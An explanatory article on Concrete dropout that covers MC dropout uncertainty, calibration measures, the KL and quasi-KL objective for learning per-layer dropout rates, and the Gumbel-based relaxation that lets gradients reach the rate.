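# Concrete dropout: learning dropout rates for approximate Bayesian inference

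## What is Bayesian about dropout, and why does the dropout rate matter?

Concrete dropout is a method for training neural networks that learns how often to switch off units at random in each layer. This random switching, called dropout, began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. If dropout stays on during prediction, repeated predictions for the same input differ, and the size of the differences can be used to estimate the model's epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could reduce. That estimate depends on the dropout rate p, the probability that a unit is switched off. Researchers used to choose p by convention or by training many networks with different rates and comparing them. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) replaced this search with gradient descent, which also fits the network's weights.

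### Ordinary dropout

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers, called the layer's units, are the inputs to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce a loss, such as the squared error on known examples.

Dropout, which Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012, multiplies a layer's inputs by a random mask z, whose entries are each 0 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p. Every example gets a new mask on every pass. At prediction time, the usual practice is to turn the masks off and multiply the units by 1 − p, so that the next layer receives roughly what it received on average in training. The code published with Concrete dropout instead divides by 1 − p while the masks are on, which serves the same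 purpose. Gal (2016) notes in the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that the original justification for dropout rested on a metaphor from sexual reproduction and had no theoretical foundation.

### Bayesian neural networks

Ordinary training ends with one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights instead. It starts from a prior p(W), which describes plausible weights before any data arrive and is often a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood p(D | W) measures how well the weights W explain the data D. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

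p(W | D) = p(D | W) p(W) / p(D)

To predict the output y for a new input x, the network averages over all possible weights and gives each setting its posterior probability. The result is the predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW

The obstacle is the evidence, p(D). It is an integral over all possible weight values, and nobody can compute it for a network with millions of weights.

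Variational inference avoids the integral. The user chooses a simple family of distributions q(W) and searches within it for the member closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The search is possible because of an identity:

log p(D) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ posterior), where ELBO = E_q[log p(D | W)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

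The left-hand side, log p(D), does not depend on q, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the divergence between q and the posterior by the same amount. If log p(D) were −100 and the ELBO −104, the divergence would be 4, and raising the ELBO to −101 would reduce it to 1. This can be done without knowing log p(D). The first term of the ELBO rewards weights that explain the data, and the second penalises a q that is far from the prior.

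### Dropout as a distribution over weights

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that networks trained with dropout already perform a form of variational inference. Their argument moves the randomness from the units to the weights. Let M be the weight matrix that training adjusts and h the layer's inputs. Setting some entries of h to zero has the same effect as setting the matching columns of M to zero, so a masked layer is an unmasked layer with the random weight matrix

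W = M diag(z)

where diag(z) is the matrix with the mask on its diagonal. Take a layer with two inputs and one output, M = (2, −1), and inputs 3 and 1. There are four possible masks, and each gives a different weight matrix and so a different function of the inputs.

| Mask | Weights W | Output | Probability if p = 0.5 | Probability if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, −1) | 5 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
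| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 6 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The table fully describes q for this layer. A layer with K inputs has 2^K masks, so for real networks q covers an enormous number of weight matrices, but its only parameters are M and p.

Dropout training can also be read as variational inference. The loss under one random mask is a one-sample estimate of the first term of the ELBO, and weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, corresponds to the KL term. Gal shows that dropout training and variational inference take the same optimization steps, up to a constant factor, if the strength of the weight decay matches the prior. With a Gaussian prior, the match is approximate and requires many hidden units. This result doesn't settle how closely such a q approximates the true posterior, which is disputed.

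### MC dropout

If each mask is a draw from q, the predictive distribution needs no new model. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout approximates it as follows:

1. Run the input through the network with the masks on and record the output.
2. Repeat with new masks until there are T outputs.
3. Take their average as the prediction.
4. Take their variance as the uncertainty that comes from the weights.
5. In regression, add 1/τ, the variance of the observation noise. The noise precision τ is a number the user sets or the model estimates.

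Suppose five passes give 2.9, 3.1, 3.3, 2.7 and 3.0. The mean is 3.0. The squared deviations are 0.01, 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0, which average to 0.04. With τ = 20, the noise variance is 0.05, the total variance is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The interval within two standard deviations of the mean runs from 2.4 to 3.6.

Five passes are too few in practice. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their plots and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for car-crash simulations, used 50. Prediction with T passes takes T times as much computation as with one, although the passes can run in parallel.

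One of Gal and Ghahramani's tests shows why the extra passes are useful. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, then used them to predict levels long after the last measurement. With the masks off, the network predicted a value that made no sense, with no indication of uncertainty. The prediction was just as bad with MC dropout, but the spread around it had grown.

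A second test, with less favourable results, showed a digit classifier an image of a 1 that they rotated step by step. At intermediate angles the network labelled it a 5, but the class probabilities from 100 passes ranged from almost 0 to almost 1, which correctly indicated that the label was uncertain. At larger angles the network wrongly labelled the image a 7 with very high confidence.

### Kinds of uncertainty and measures of calibration

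In the five-pass example, 0.04 of the variance is epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model and shrinks with more data. The other 0.05 is aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the observations. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where the next reading is still noisy even after a hundred measurements.

Suppose a classification network must tell dogs from cats, and its average probability of "dog" over many passes is 0.5. If every pass gives 0.5, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because the image is ambiguous under every sampled network. If half the passes give 0 and half give 1, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the prediction depends on which network is sampled. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, equals 1 bit for the averaged prediction in both cases. Subtracting the average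 entropy of the single passes leaves the epistemic part, which is 1 − 1 = 0 bits in the first case and 1 − 0 = 1 bit in the second.

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it agrees with the observed error. For example, about 180 out of 200 of a model's 90% confidence intervals should contain the true value. If only 150 do, the coverage is 75% and the model is overconfident.

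Negative log likelihood scores the prediction and its uncertainty together, and lower is better. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and variance σ² it is

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

With μ = 3.0, σ = 0.3 and a true value of 3.6, the score is −0.29 + 2.00 = 1.71. Claiming σ = 0.1 for the same prediction would raise it to 16.6, and claiming σ = 6 would raise it to 2.7, so the measure punishes false confidence severely and needless vagueness mildly. (MC dropout really produces a mixture of T Gaussians, and Gal averages their likelihoods before taking the logarithm.)

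The common measure for classifiers is expected calibration error. It groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by each group's share of the predictions. If 60 of 100 predictions have confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.80, and the other 40 have confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.65, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. But as Valdenegro-Toro points out, a classifier that gives every prediction the same confidence has a calibration error of zero if that confidence equals its accuracy, even though the confidence doesn't show which predictions are more likely to be correct.

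### What a fixed rate does to the uncertainty

MC dropout does not guarantee calibrated uncertainty, partly because the uncertainty depends on the dropout rate. The two-input layer above has a mean output of (1 − p) × 5 and a variance of p(1 − p) × (6² + 1²). At p = 0.5, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 3.04. Suppose 2.5 is the correct answer and the data leave little doubt about it, so the standard deviation should be small. Halving the weights halves the standard deviation to 1.52, but it also halves the mean to 1.25, which is wrong. Lowering the rate to p = 0.1 instead, and rescaling the weights to keep the mean at 2.5, reduces the standard deviation to 1.01.

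Gal and colleagues argue that in any network with a fixed dropout rate p, larger weights produce a larger spread in the predictions. Epistemic uncertainty could be zero only if the weights were zero, and a network with zero weights cannot fit the data. Training therefore settles on a compromise between fitting the data and keeping the spread small. They call this a degeneracy of the fixed-rate model.

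The link between the dropout rate and uncertainty is looser in a deep network than in a single layer. Many units can carry the same signal, so their random losses partly cancel, and later layers can reshape the noise from earlier ones. Gal and Ghahramani saw a sign of this in their carbon dioxide experiment. Networks with the saturating tanh non-linearity and a dropout rate of 0.1 at first had smaller uncertainty than those with a rate of 0.2, but by the end of training their uncertainties were almost indistinguishable.

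Other experiments on the dropout rate gave mixed results. The *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) tested networks that predict the energy of groups of atoms. Raising the rate above 0.1 widened the uncertainty bands for stretched diamond and brought them closer to the actual errors, but changed little for compressed diamond. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN* (2025), on a particle-tracking network, reports that the uncertainty kept the same order of magnitude at all rates below 30%, and concludes that the choice of rate does not matter. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment used one network, trained at 10%, and varied the rate only at prediction time, so it could not show the effect of training at another rate. Uncertainties of the same order of magnitude can also differ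 by a factor of two, which can decide whether they are well calibrated.

A dropout rate near zero leaves almost no variance between passes, whereas a very high rate destroys the signal. In one of Gal's experiments, a network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units underfitted at a rate of 0.75 and failed to converge at 0.9. The best rate between these extremes depends on the other settings. With the noise precision fixed at 50, a network without dropout could not capture the full range of noise in the data, and adding dropout helped. With the precision at 10, the network fitted well without dropout, and a rate of 0.5 lowered its test likelihood.

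### Why searching for the rate is costly

One way to choose the dropout rate is a grid search, which involves training a network at each of several rates and keeping the rate that gives the best likelihood on held-out data. This is feasible when all layers share a single rate. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain-tumour classification, tried nine values between 0.2 and 0.6. But layers differ in size and function, and there is no reason why one rate should suit them all.

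Grid search becomes impractical when each layer has its own dropout rate. Five candidate values in each of ten layers give 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations, and at one day of training for each, the search would take almost 27,000 years. The crash-simulation network has 25 layers with their own rates, which would give about 3 × 10^17 combinations. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next setting to try, needs far fewer runs, but each run still requires training a network. In computer vision, where training a single model can take days, Gal and colleagues found that most practitioners left the rate at 0.5. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.05 and 0.005 for small networks on small datasets, so a reasonable rate in one setting can be a hundred times too high in another.

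A grid search is impractical when data keep arriving. More data should mean less epistemic uncertainty, and so a lower dropout rate. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its own actions, every episode adds data. Repeating the search after each episode would mean resetting the agent and retraining it on all the data collected so far, once for each candidate rate.

A fixed dropout rate can make an agent perform worse later in training. Gal and Ghahramani trained a simulated agent with a dropout rate of 0.1 that chose each action from a single random pass through the network, so that its uncertainty led it to explore. It reached good rewards within 25 batches of training, while a standard agent that explored by making occasional random moves took 175. After about 1,000 batches, the dropout agent's results got worse because the dropout masks kept producing random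 moves when there was little left to explore. A schedule that lowers the rate over time would help, but someone has to design it before knowing how fast the agent will learn.

Concrete dropout learns the rates along with the weights in a single training run. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace engineering simulations, adopts it for this reason but cautions that a layer's learned rate does not directly measure that layer's contribution to the uncertainty. The user still chooses some settings, and *Model-independent calibration of gamma-ray bursts with Bayesian neural networks* (2026) lists three: a temperature that controls how closely the relaxed masks resemble zeros and ones, a length-scale that sets the strength of the prior, and the noise precision τ.

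## What objective lets a network choose its own dropout rate?

Gradient descent cannot learn the dropout rate by minimizing the training loss, because a rate of zero always does at least as well as any other. The average loss over many masks is never lower than the loss under the best of those masks, and a network without dropout can match that best loss by permanently applying the mask to its weights.

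In the two-input layer from the previous section, with a correct output of 2.5, lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.1 at a constant mean output reduces the mean squared error from 9.25 to 1.03. At p = 0 the error disappears. In general, if input i contributes a_i to the output on average, the expected squared error of such a layer is

(y − Σ a_i)² + p/(1 − p) · Σ a_i²

The first part does not depend on p, and the second is zero only when p is zero.

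Ordinary weight decay, which penalises squared weights, also favours a dropout rate of zero, because a layer with a higher rate needs larger weights to produce the same average output.

Grid search compares dropout rates on held-out data, so it doesn't need the extra term that gradient descent on the training data needs to set against the loss. Gal and colleagues note that choosing this term is not trivial, since the aim is good epistemic uncertainty rather than the best performance. They took the term from variational inference, in which training can adjust both the dropout rates and the matrices M to raise the ELBO.

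### The full objective

The quantity to minimise is the negative ELBO divided by the number of training examples, N. On a random batch of B examples it is

loss = −(1/B) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, W_i) + (1/N) KL(q ‖ prior)

Here W_i is the set of weight matrices after applying a fresh dropout mask for example i. The first term is the average negative log likelihood. In regression with Gaussian noise, it equals the average squared error times τ/2, plus a constant. The ELBO counts the log likelihood of every example but the KL divergence only once, so dividing by N leaves the KL term with a factor of 1/N, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

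Both q and the prior treat the layers as independent, so the KL divergence is a sum with one term per layer. For a layer with K inputs it is, up to constants,

KL = l²(1 − p)/2 · ‖M‖² − K · H(p)

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Here ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. The prior gives every weight a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/l², where l is the prior length-scale. H(p) is the entropy of a random switch that is off with probability p. It is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and has its maximum, log 2 (about 0.69), at p = 0.5.

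The entropy term, which contains H(p), does not depend on the weights, so standard dropout, which fixes the rate p, can leave it out without affecting training. Gal and Ghahramani absorbed it into an unspecified constant in their original derivation. When training also adjusts p, the entropy term is needed to stop the rate from falling to zero.

### Deriving the KL term

Each input to the layer has its own column in M, a vector m of d weights, one for each output. Dropout either keeps the whole column or replaces it with zeros, so the column has only two possible values under q: the zero vector, with probability p, and m, with probability 1 − p.

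The derivation is simplest if the prior is also restricted to separate points. Gal uses a quantised Gaussian, which starts from a fine grid of weight vectors, such as all those that a computer can represent. The probability of each grid point w is proportional to the Gaussian density there:

prior(w) = exp(−l²‖w‖²/2) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The KL divergence is the average, under q, of log(q/prior). Grid points to which q gives no probability contribute nothing, which leaves two contributions to add:

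1. At the zero vector, q equals p and the prior equals 1/Z. The contribution is p(log p + log Z).
2. At m, q equals 1 − p and the prior equals exp(−l²‖m‖²/2)/Z. The contribution is (1 − p)(log(1 − p) + l²‖m‖²/2 + log Z).
3. In the sum, p log p and (1 − p) log(1 − p) make −H(p), and the two parts with log Z make a single log Z. The divergence for one column is therefore l²(1 − p)/2 · ‖m‖² − H(p) + log Z.
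4. The K columns have independent masks, so their divergences add up. The squared lengths add up to ‖M‖² and the entropies to K · H(p).

The remaining constant, K log Z, depends on neither M nor p and has no effect on their gradients. For the two-input layer with M = (2, −1) and l = 1, the formula gives these values:

| p | Weight term | Entropy term | KL without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 0.00 | 2.50 |
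| 0.1 | 2.25 | −0.65 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | −1.39 | −0.14 |
| 0.78 | 0.55 | −1.05 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.65 | −0.40 |

A true KL divergence cannot be negative. Some of these values are, because they omit the constant.

The formula assumes that m is not exactly zero. If m were zero, the column's two values would coincide, and the entropy would be zero at any dropout rate. For any nonzero m, the entropy is H(p), however close together the two values are and even if switching between them has no noticeable effect on the output.

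### How each term moves the rate

Three parts of the objective depend on the dropout rate p. The table shows which way each one moves p if M stays the same.

| Part of the objective | Moves p towards | Strength increases with |
|---|---|---|
| Average negative log likelihood | 0 | the number of examples N, relative to the other parts |
| Weight term, l²(1 − p)/2 · ‖M‖² | 1 | the length-scale and the size of the weights |
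| Entropy term, −K · H(p) | 0.5 | the number of inputs K |

The entropy term has slope −K log((1 − p)/p), so gradient descent on this term pushes the dropout rate p toward 0.5. The size of the slope is 0.41K at p = 0.4 and 4.6K at p = 0.01, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. With finite data, the best rate is therefore never exactly zero, although it can be too small to matter.

The published program adjusts the log odds of p, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of p itself, which keeps the rate between 0 and 1. This multiplies every gradient with respect to p by p(1 − p). The entropy term's gradient is about 0.20K at p = 0.1 but 0.05K at p = 0.01, so under plain gradient descent, a rate that has fallen close to zero recovers slowly.

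The factor K gives wide layers higher dropout rates than narrow ones, other things being equal. In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, Gal notes that p moves towards 0.5 in large models and attributes this to the scaling of the entropy term.

The weight term decreases as p rises, because a column that is usually zero is usually at the centre of the prior. Gal and colleagues note on their conference poster that very large weights force p to 1, which drops everything. Together, the two parts of the KL term favour a rate between 0.5 and 1. For the layer in the first table, the KL term is lowest at about p = 0.78. With no data, the weights would also shrink towards zero, and p would settle at 0.5.

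The likelihood works in the opposite direction once the weights have adjusted to the data, since random masks add error. A rough calculation shows how the balance depends on N and K. Suppose that the average negative log likelihood rises by 0.05 for each unit increase in p, and ignore the weight term. The slopes then cancel when

log((1 − p)/p) = 0.05 · N/K

With K = 100, the solution is p = 0.49 for 100 examples, 0.38 for 1,000 and 0.007 for 10,000. In real training the rate falls more gradually, because the weights also change and can make the output less sensitive to dropped units. In a network with 1,024 units per hidden layer, Gal and colleagues found rates near 0.5 with 10 training examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000.

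For linear regression, Gal proved that dropout disappears in the limit of infinite data. When the weights take their best values for a given p, the loss per example tends to

a − bᵀ(Σ + p/(1 − p) · Λ)⁻¹ b

Here, a is the average squared output, b contains the average product of each input with the output, Σ contains the average products of the inputs with one another, and Λ is the diagonal of Σ. The term with Λ acts like a penalty on the weights and vanishes only at p = 0. Any positive rate therefore increases the loss if no input is always zero and b is not zero. The proof does not cover deep networks, where a rate of zero is still among the best choices in the limit, but other rates can come very close if many units carry the same signal.

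Other forms of dropout have different KL terms, which can affect the rate quite differently. Gaussian dropout multiplies units by random numbers with mean 1 and variance α instead of switching them off. Gal and colleagues note that researchers who tried to learn α had to cap it at 1, because the approximation to the KL divergence fails beyond that. *Neural Variational Dropout Processes* (2025) describes the opposite problem in a method that predicts dropout rates from a small set of examples. The method's KL term keeps these rates close to the ones predicted from a larger set. Early in training, the gradients of this term can exceed those of the likelihood and drive the rates to zero, so the method restricts the rates to between 0.01 and 0.99.

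### The form used in the code

The published code has a weight term that looks different, because the code divides the masked inputs by 1 − p. Let V be the weight matrix that the program stores. An input that survives the mask passes through the weights V/(1 − p), and this is the matrix that the derivation calls M. Substituting M = V/(1 − p) into the weight term gives

l²(1 − p)/2 · ‖V‖²/(1 − p)² = l²‖V‖² / (2(1 − p))

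In this form the weight term increases with p, whereas in the original form it decreases, so its direct effect on the dropout rate is reversed. For example, M = (2, −1) at p = 0.5 with l = 1 corresponds to V = (1, −0.5), and both forms give 1.25. If p rises to 0.6, the term falls to 1.00 with M fixed but rises to 1.56 with V fixed.

The two results hold different quantities fixed. With M fixed, a higher rate makes the same weights present less often. With V fixed, the average weights stay the same, so the surviving weights must be larger, and the prior penalizes large weights. The slope of the likelihood term also differs, because a higher rate lowers the average output when M is fixed but not when V is fixed.

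The two forms still have the same optimum, because for any p below 1, each pair (M, p) corresponds to exactly one pair (V, p) with the same value of the whole objective. Gradient descent may take a different path to the optimum in each form, and in a deep network with many local optima it may end in different places.

It is easy to mix the two forms by mistake. If a program divides the inputs by 1 − p but multiplies ‖V‖² by 1 − p, its weight term is (1 − p)² times the correct value, or a quarter of it at p = 0.5, and moves the dropout rate in the wrong direction. The abbreviated code on the poster by Gal and colleagues multiplies ‖V‖² by neither 1 − p nor 1/(1 − p), so the weight term would have no direct effect on p in a program that copied the code unchanged. The complete code also multiplies the weight and entropy terms by coefficients that the user derives from l, τ and N.

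### Why the KL divergence is undefined

The derivation used a prior on a grid, but the usual prior for a Bayesian neural network is a continuous Gaussian, for which the KL divergence in the objective does not exist. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) explains that the divergence is defined only if q gives probability zero to every set of weights to which the prior gives probability zero. A continuous Gaussian gives probability zero to any single point, but dropout gives probability p to the zero vector and 1 − p to one other point. The ratio inside the logarithm then has a zero in the denominator, and q is said to be singular with respect to the prior.

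The posterior is the prior reweighted by the likelihood, so any point with zero probability under the prior also has zero probability under the posterior. The divergence from q to the posterior, which variational inference is supposed to minimise, is therefore undefined as well. This holds for every M and every p, so the original objective cannot be used to rank dropout distributions.

The relaxed masks of Concrete dropout, which take values between 0 and 1, do not solve the problem either. They spread each column's probability along the line segment from zero to m. If the column has two or more weights, a continuous Gaussian also assigns that segment zero probability.

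There are two ways to repair the objective. Gal and Ghahramani used the first in 2015. They replaced each of the two points with a narrow Gaussian of standard deviation σ, so that q became a continuous mixture:

q(w) = p · N(0, σ²I) + (1 − p) · N(m, σ²I)

If the two Gaussians hardly overlap, the divergence for one column is approximately

l²(1 − p)/2 · ‖m‖² − H(p) + (d/2)(l²σ² − log(l²σ²) − 1)

The first two parts are the same as before. The third depends on neither m nor p, but it goes to infinity as σ goes to zero. With l = 1, it is 6.4 per weight at σ = 0.001 and 13.3 at σ = 0.000001. Gal and Ghahramani suggested a σ of about 10⁻³³, so small that the noise is effectively zero on a computer. The constant is then about 75 per weight, which lowers the ELBO of a network with a million weights by about 75 million. This doesn't affect the training gradients, but a bound so far from log p(D)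 gives almost no information about it.

The second repair is the quantised prior, which Gal proposed partly because of this constant. Since q and the prior share the same grid, the divergence is well defined. Gal describes the bound as tighter because it does not depend on σ. But the constant log Z also goes to infinity as the grid spacing shrinks, because a finer grid leaves less probability for each point. With l = 1 and a spacing of 0.001, log Z is 7.8 per weight. Gradient descent also does not keep the weights on the grid. Gal therefore treated the parameters as continuous during optimisation, a step that Hron and colleagues criticise because the thesis does not specify it precisely.

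### The quasi-KL divergence and what it bounds

Hron, who is also an author of *Concrete Dropout*, proved with Matthews and Ghahramani that the two repairs lead to the same place. Take the KL divergence with added noise, or the one on a grid, and subtract a number that depends on the noise or the grid but not on M, p or the prior. As the noise shrinks or the grid becomes finer, that number goes to infinity, but the remainder converges. Both methods have the same limit, which Hron and colleagues call the quasi-KL divergence:

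QKL(q ‖ prior) = E_q[log(q(w) / π(w))]

Here q(w) is the probability that q gives to the point w, and π(w) is the density of the continuous prior at that point. For dropout, the limit is l²(1 − p)/2 · ‖M‖² − K · H(p) plus constants, which is the KL term that Concrete dropout uses. This result makes the objective better justified, since neither the entropy term nor the weight term depends on which repair one chooses. Unlike Gal's derivation for the noise method, the proof does not assume that the weight vectors are randomly distributed or that they become longer as their dimension increases. Neither assumption is certain to hold for trained weights.

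The quasi-KL divergence is not a true divergence, because it compares a probability with a density. Hron and colleagues split it into two parts. Let S be the set of points that q uses, and let prior_S be the prior restricted to S and rescaled to add up to one. Then

QKL(q ‖ prior) = KL(q ‖ prior_S) − log Σ_S π(w)

The first part is an ordinary KL divergence on the set S. For a single column with l‖m‖ = 1, the prior density at m is 0.61 times the density at zero, so the first part is zero when p = 0.62. The second part favours sets of points where the prior density is high. It has no counterpart in ordinary variational inference, and because of it the minimum of the quasi-KL divergence depends on the points and can be negative.

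The cost of this repair is that the objective no longer bounds the log marginal likelihood, log p(D). An ordinary ELBO can never exceed log p(D), which is the logarithm of an integral over all possible weights. When the quasi-KL divergence replaces the KL divergence, the upper limit becomes the logarithm of a sum over the points in S:

log Σ_S p(D | w) π(w)

This sum can be much larger or much smaller than the integral. Suppose a model has one weight, and the product of likelihood and prior density is 50 on an interval of length 0.01 and zero elsewhere. The integral is 0.5, with logarithm −0.7. If both points of q lie in that interval, the sum is 100, with logarithm 4.6. A well-chosen q can then reach an objective of 4.6, which is 5.3 above the logarithm of the integral that the ELBO is supposed to bound from below.

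An improvement in the objective is also no longer guaranteed to bring q closer to the posterior. With the quasi-KL divergence, the objective's upper limit changes with M, because M determines the points in S. The objective may improve because the probabilities match the posterior better on those points, or only because the points have moved to a region of higher density.

Comparisons between priors become unreliable for the same reason. Hron and colleagues suggest this may explain why users have to choose prior settings such as l by testing on held-out data. The quasi-KL divergence falls without limit if l increases while the weights shrink towards zero, so learning l together with M and p could produce a network that ignores its inputs.

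The objective can still lead to sensible approximations. Hron and colleagues tested it on a problem with a known answer, approximating a Gaussian in many dimensions with one confined to fewer dimensions, where the ordinary KL divergence is also undefined. Minimising the quasi-KL divergence selects the directions in which the original Gaussian varies most, which is the solution of principal component analysis, a standard method for simplifying data. The objective also has local optima at other combinations of directions, where gradient descent might get stuck. They leave open whether the objective gives a good approximation to the posterior of a neural network.

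Gal's tests of fixed rates, described in the previous section, also show that the objective can favour the wrong dropout rate. Gal compared the ELBO with the likelihood of test data at noise precisions of 10, 20 and 50, and the ELBO was highest at p = 0.5 in all three cases. Networks with a higher ELBO also had a higher test likelihood when the precision was 20 or 50. At a precision of 10, however, a rate of 0.5 gave a lower test likelihood than no dropout, so optimising the ELBO by gradient descent would have moved away from the better network.

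Gal suggests that the entropy term outweighed the data because the network was large and the dataset small. In a further experiment with a thousand times as much data, the ELBO and the test likelihood agreed again at a precision of 10, which supports this explanation. Gal also considers that the dropout rate may be part of the model rather than of q, in which case changing it would change the evidence.

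The equivalence between dropout training and variational inference only requires the two to have the same gradients for the weights. When the dropout rate p is fixed, the entropy term K · H(p) doesn't affect those gradients, so any other function of p could replace it without changing how the network learns. The success of ordinary dropout is therefore not evidence for this particular term. The support for it comes from its derivation from q and the prior, and from how well the learned rates perform.

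## How can gradients reach the rate of an on-or-off mask?

The KL term of the objective is an explicit formula in p, so its slope is easy to compute. The likelihood term is harder because it depends on p only through random masks. To draw a mask entry, a program samples u uniformly between 0 and 1 and drops the unit if u is greater than 1 − p. With p = 0.1 and u = 0.85, the unit stays, and it still stays if p rises to 0.11, because 0.85 is less than 0.89. Backpropagation, which computes gradients by applying the chain rule backwards through the network, therefore gives a slope of zero for almost every u. The exception is u = 1 − p, where the mask jumps and has no slope.

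The average loss over all masks changes smoothly with the dropout rate p. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and the loss is 1 plus 0.001 for each dropped unit. The average loss is then 1 + p, and its slope is 1. In a real network, computing this average would mean running the network with all 2^1000 masks, so training has to estimate the slope from a few of them.

### Score-function and pathwise estimators

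The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, needs only the value of the loss. Let z mark the dropped units with a 1 and the others with a 0, and let f(z) be the loss. Then

slope = E[f(z) · d log q(z)/dp]

For a layer with K inputs, the second factor is (number of dropped units − Kp) / (p(1 − p)). If masks that drop more units tend to have higher losses, the product is positive on average. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many masks is the true slope.

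Single estimates can be far off. In the example, the true slope is 1, but a mask that drops 110 units has a loss of 1.11 and gives an estimate of 123, while a mask that drops 90 gives −121. The standard deviation of the estimates is 116. Subtracting the average loss from f(z), a correction called a baseline, reduces this to 1.4 without changing the average estimate. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, note that the variance of the plain estimator grows in proportion to the number of random variables, which is a serious problem for wide layers. Gal and colleagues tried the score-function estimator first and found its variance unmanageable. They give no figures and don't mention whether they used a baseline.

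The pathwise estimator, also known as the reparametrisation trick, also uses the derivatives of the loss. It requires a sample that is a smooth function of the parameter and of noise whose distribution is fixed. A Gaussian variable has this form: μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Its slope is 1 with respect to μ and ε with respect to σ. If mask entries had such a form, the chain rule would give

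slope = Σ (∂f/∂z_i) · (dz_i/dp)

The noise that each unit contributes to this sum depends on the unit's own effect on the loss, whereas in the score-function estimator it depends on the size of the whole loss. But this sum can't be used with ordinary dropout masks, because a function of u and p that takes only the values 0 and 1 is flat except where it jumps.

### From Gumbel noise to a smooth mask

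The solution starts from the Gumbel-max trick, another way to draw a discrete variable. For each option, the trick draws a uniform number u and computes g = −log(−log u), which follows a Gumbel distribution. It then adds g to the logarithm of the option's probability and chooses the option with the largest total. Each option is chosen with exactly its own probability.

For a unit with p = 0.1, suppose the random numbers are 0.95 for "drop" and 0.5 for "keep". The "drop" total, −2.30 + 2.97 = 0.67, is larger than the "keep" total, −0.11 + 0.37 = 0.26, so the unit is off.

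With only two options, the comparison needs just one random number. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, use the fact that the difference between two Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, the same distribution as log(u/(1 − u)) for a uniform u. Write logit x for log(x/(1 − x)). The unit is off if

logit p + logit u > 0

This condition is the same as u > 1 − p, so the trick has led back to the original rule. The difference is that p now enters through a smooth sum, and only the final comparison with zero is abrupt. Replacing this step with a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), makes the whole expression smooth:

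z = sigmoid((logit p + logit u) / t)

The relaxation temperature t sets how steep the sigmoid is. The variable z has a binary Concrete distribution, where "Concrete" is short for "continuous relaxation of discrete". Jang and colleagues independently discovered the same family of distributions and called it Gumbel-softmax, after the softmax function that replaces the sigmoid when there are more than two options.

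Here z close to 1 marks a dropped unit, so the mask that multiplies the layer's input is 1 − z. Some papers use the opposite convention. In *Model-independent calibration of gamma-ray bursts with Bayesian neural networks*, the formula for z is identical, but p is the probability of keeping a unit, so the mask is z. Combining one paper's mask with the other's definition of p would turn a dropout rate of 0.1 into 0.9.

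The slope of z with respect to the dropout rate is

dz/dp = z(1 − z) / (t · p(1 − p))

With p = 0.1 and t = 0.1, the formulas give these values:

| u | z | Mask, 1 − z | dz/dp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0000000003 | 1.00 | 0.00000003 |
| 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 27.8 |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 8.1 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000000004 |

Only units whose u is close to the threshold of 0.9 have much effect on the gradient. About 9% of units have a slope above 1, and most of the others have a slope of nearly zero. The slope still averages about 1, which is correct because raising p by 0.01 drops about 1% more of the units.

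Most entries of a relaxed mask are close to 0 or 1. The probability that an entry z is below some value x is sigmoid(t · logit x − logit p). At these settings, 87% of entries are above 0.95, 8% are below 0.05, and 5% lie between. Rounding z to 0 or 1 gives exactly the original on-or-off variable at any temperature, because z is above 0.5 only when u is above 1 − p.

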